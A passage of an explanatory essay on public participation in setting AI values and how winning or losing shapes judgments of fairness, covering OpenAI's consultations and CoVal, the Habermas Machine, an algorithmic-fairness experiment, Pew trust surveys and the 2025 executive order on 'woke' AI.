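Some participants therefore lost to the company rather than to other participants, which makes the process more like an advisory referendum than an election. The refusals may have been wise, since someone ranking chatbot answers has little reason to think about mass political targeting. OpenAI also explained that it postponed erotica because the safeguards weren't ready, which is close to what the meta-analysis on explanations called an excuse, and that it refused tailored political content because such content is dangerous, which is a justification. If excuses work better, as that analysis found, participants should have reacted better to the postponement than to the refusal. We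 don't know whether they did, because the researchers didn't take the final proposals back to them. The researchers named greater legitimacy as a key goal but published no measure of it.

OpenAI returned to the disagreements in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released two versions of the criteria that the same participants had written and rated for judging each answer. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

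Keeping the minority's criteria on record hardly changed which answers scored best. The two versions put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time. This may be partly because the full version multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so only the author rated each one, and it counted half as much as an equally well-rated criterion that 16 people rated.

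In a follow-up with new answers, the scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. So even criteria that come directly from a group can be a poor guide to what many of its members want. The follow-up brought back 685 of the original participants to rank more answers, and it would have been a good opportunity to ask what they thought of the consultation. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public input.

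### An AI that writes the compromise

Another approach is to reduce the number of losers by helping people agree before anybody decides. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The researchers trained it on the reactions of earlier participants to maximise the group's approval, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

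The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after using the system, while groups whose members only shared their opinions did not.

Tessler and colleagues report that the system didn't just side with the majority and that its group statements gave dissenting views a prominent place. That is good for a minority, but a rule often can't accommodate both views the way a statement can. An AI that shops for a family, for example, has to either buy the meat or refuse. The convergence in participants' views is also hard to interpret. Someone who changes their mind during the discussion is no longer on the losing side, which is a success if the arguments persuaded them but less of one if a fluent draft made the disagreement seem smaller than it was.

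The rating of how unbiased the statements were is probably the closest any of these projects came to measuring perceived fairness. But it compares an AI mediator with a human one, averaged over all participants. Measuring a winner-loser gap would mean comparing people whose views shaped the final statement with people whose views did not, under the same mediator. The groups also weren't making binding decisions, so even dissenters had little to lose.

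### Rating an algorithm after it has judged you

An experiment on a decision that did matter to people suggests what such a comparison might find. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who would earn a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each of the 579 workers in the analysis read how a team had built the algorithm, saw its error rates for different groups, and then learned whether they had passed. The researchers had in fact assigned passes and fails at random.

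They also varied the error rates. Some workers saw nearly identical rates for every group. Others saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The workers then rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points and evidence of bias lowered it by 0.40, so the personal result mattered about two and a half times as much. For workers who had expected to pass, the estimates give these ratings:

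| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for every group | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Very unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Workers who passed a visibly biased algorithm rated it as fairer than workers who failed an even-handed algorithm rated theirs. Failing lowered judged fairness somewhat less than an unwelcome decision did in the Swedish experiments, where the average drop was 1.4 points.

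Some of this could be reasonable, because a worker who deserved to pass and failed has evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But even among the 153 workers who had expected to fail, those who failed rated the algorithm as less fair than those who passed. For those who failed, the result matched what they expected, so it gave them no new reason to think the algorithm was wrong. This is better evidence of bias in people's judgments than a change in confidence after an election, because voters can often justify such a change.

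How the team had built the algorithm made almost no difference to how fair people judged it to be. Wang and colleagues varied whether an outside firm or the company's own staff had designed it, whether the company published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Together, these and the remaining design features explained less than 1% of the variation in judged fairness. Evidence of bias was more damaging when an outside firm had designed the algorithm or when the company had published details about it. The second result makes sense, because openness helps a procedure only if what people see is good.

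As in the Swedish experiments, the ratio of the two effects is not the ratio *b*/*a* from the rating model. The participants were all American online workers in 2019, but Pfeuffer's experiment with AI systems had results in the same direction.

For an AI assistant, an unfavourable result might be a refusal or an answer the user dislikes. A company that asks users whether its AI's values are fair will partly be measuring how often the AI gave them what they wanted. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about any system that relies on its users to judge its fairness.

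### Trust in the government to regulate AI

The largest surveys in this area concern regulators rather than AI systems. Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump, how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. These are the percentages with little or no confidence, from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

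| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 2024 | 70 | 54 | −16 |
| The US government | 2026 | 61 | 74 | +13 |
| US companies | 2024 | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| US companies | 2026 | 53 | 65 | +12 |

The partisan gap over the government reversed when the presidency changed hands, a swing of 29 points. Most of this change is not visible in the national total, which rose only five points, from 62% to 67%.

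The parties' general feelings about AI don't explain the gap in whom they trust to deal with it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025.

Losers changed their minds more than winners, with a 20-point change among Democrats and nine among Republicans. For trust in vote counts, most of the change comes from winners. One possible reason for the difference is that a vote count is over, while the winning party has yet to write the regulation. Republicans may also distrust regulation in general, which would limit how much a Republican president could raise their confidence. Democrats also had policies to react to as well as a defeat, since Trump issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI in January 2025.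 The surveys can't separate Democrats' judgment of those policies from their disappointment about the election.

The change in opinion about companies is harder to explain by who won the election, because companies aren't elected. Democrats and Republicans held almost identical opinions of them in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026. Democrats may see the companies as allies of the administration, or expect a Republican government to restrain them less. Either way, a company that ran its own procedure for setting AI values would not start with equal trust from both parties.

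Giving the job to a body outside American politics might not solve this either. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Democrats were more likely to trust a foreign regulator they can't vote for than their own government. Perhaps they expected its rules to be closer to what they wanted, as the expected favorability part of the rating model would predict, or they just like the EU more. The parties agreed only on China, which 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted.

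### The order on "woke" AI

In July 2025 Trump used the government's buying power to influence the values of AI models. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

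The order's complaint is partly about who had been choosing the values. It gives examples of models that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, or refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while producing them for other races. Developers had trained these models without asking the public. Conservatives who disliked the results had lost under a procedure that gave them no vote, and they could change it once their side held the presidency. Trump claimed wide support for the change, saying Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

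The principles are popular in the abstract. A greater emphasis on objectivity and impartiality was one of the main differences between the constitution written by Anthropic's 1,002 participants and the company's own. The dispute is over what counts as neutral. The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers, and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology. Someone who thinks those concepts describe real facts would call a model trained to leave them out biased. That person and a supporter of the order could vote for the same principle on Polis, so agreement on a general principle may do little to resolve the original disagreement about values.

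The order is milder than its title suggests. It applies to what the government buys, and it advises the government to be hesitant about regulating AI models in the private market. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The guidance is supposed to avoid requiring disclosure of a model's internal parameters where practicable. Disclosing documents like the system prompt would also help the losing side, whichever it is, check which values a company has chosen.

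In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies also had to review existing contracts and bring them into line, and to update their own procedures by 11 March 2026 (Government Executive, 2025). The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May, in a letter with the same title.

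Pew's surveys can't show whether these instructions have increased public trust, the aim stated in their title. The February 2026 survey came after the order and the budget office's guidance, but Pew asked about regulating AI in general. Democrats' low confidence that month may have had nothing to do with the order, and Republicans' higher confidence isn't evidence that they approved of it. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the order to some respondents and a similar order from a Democratic president to others, then ask both groups whether a president should have that power.
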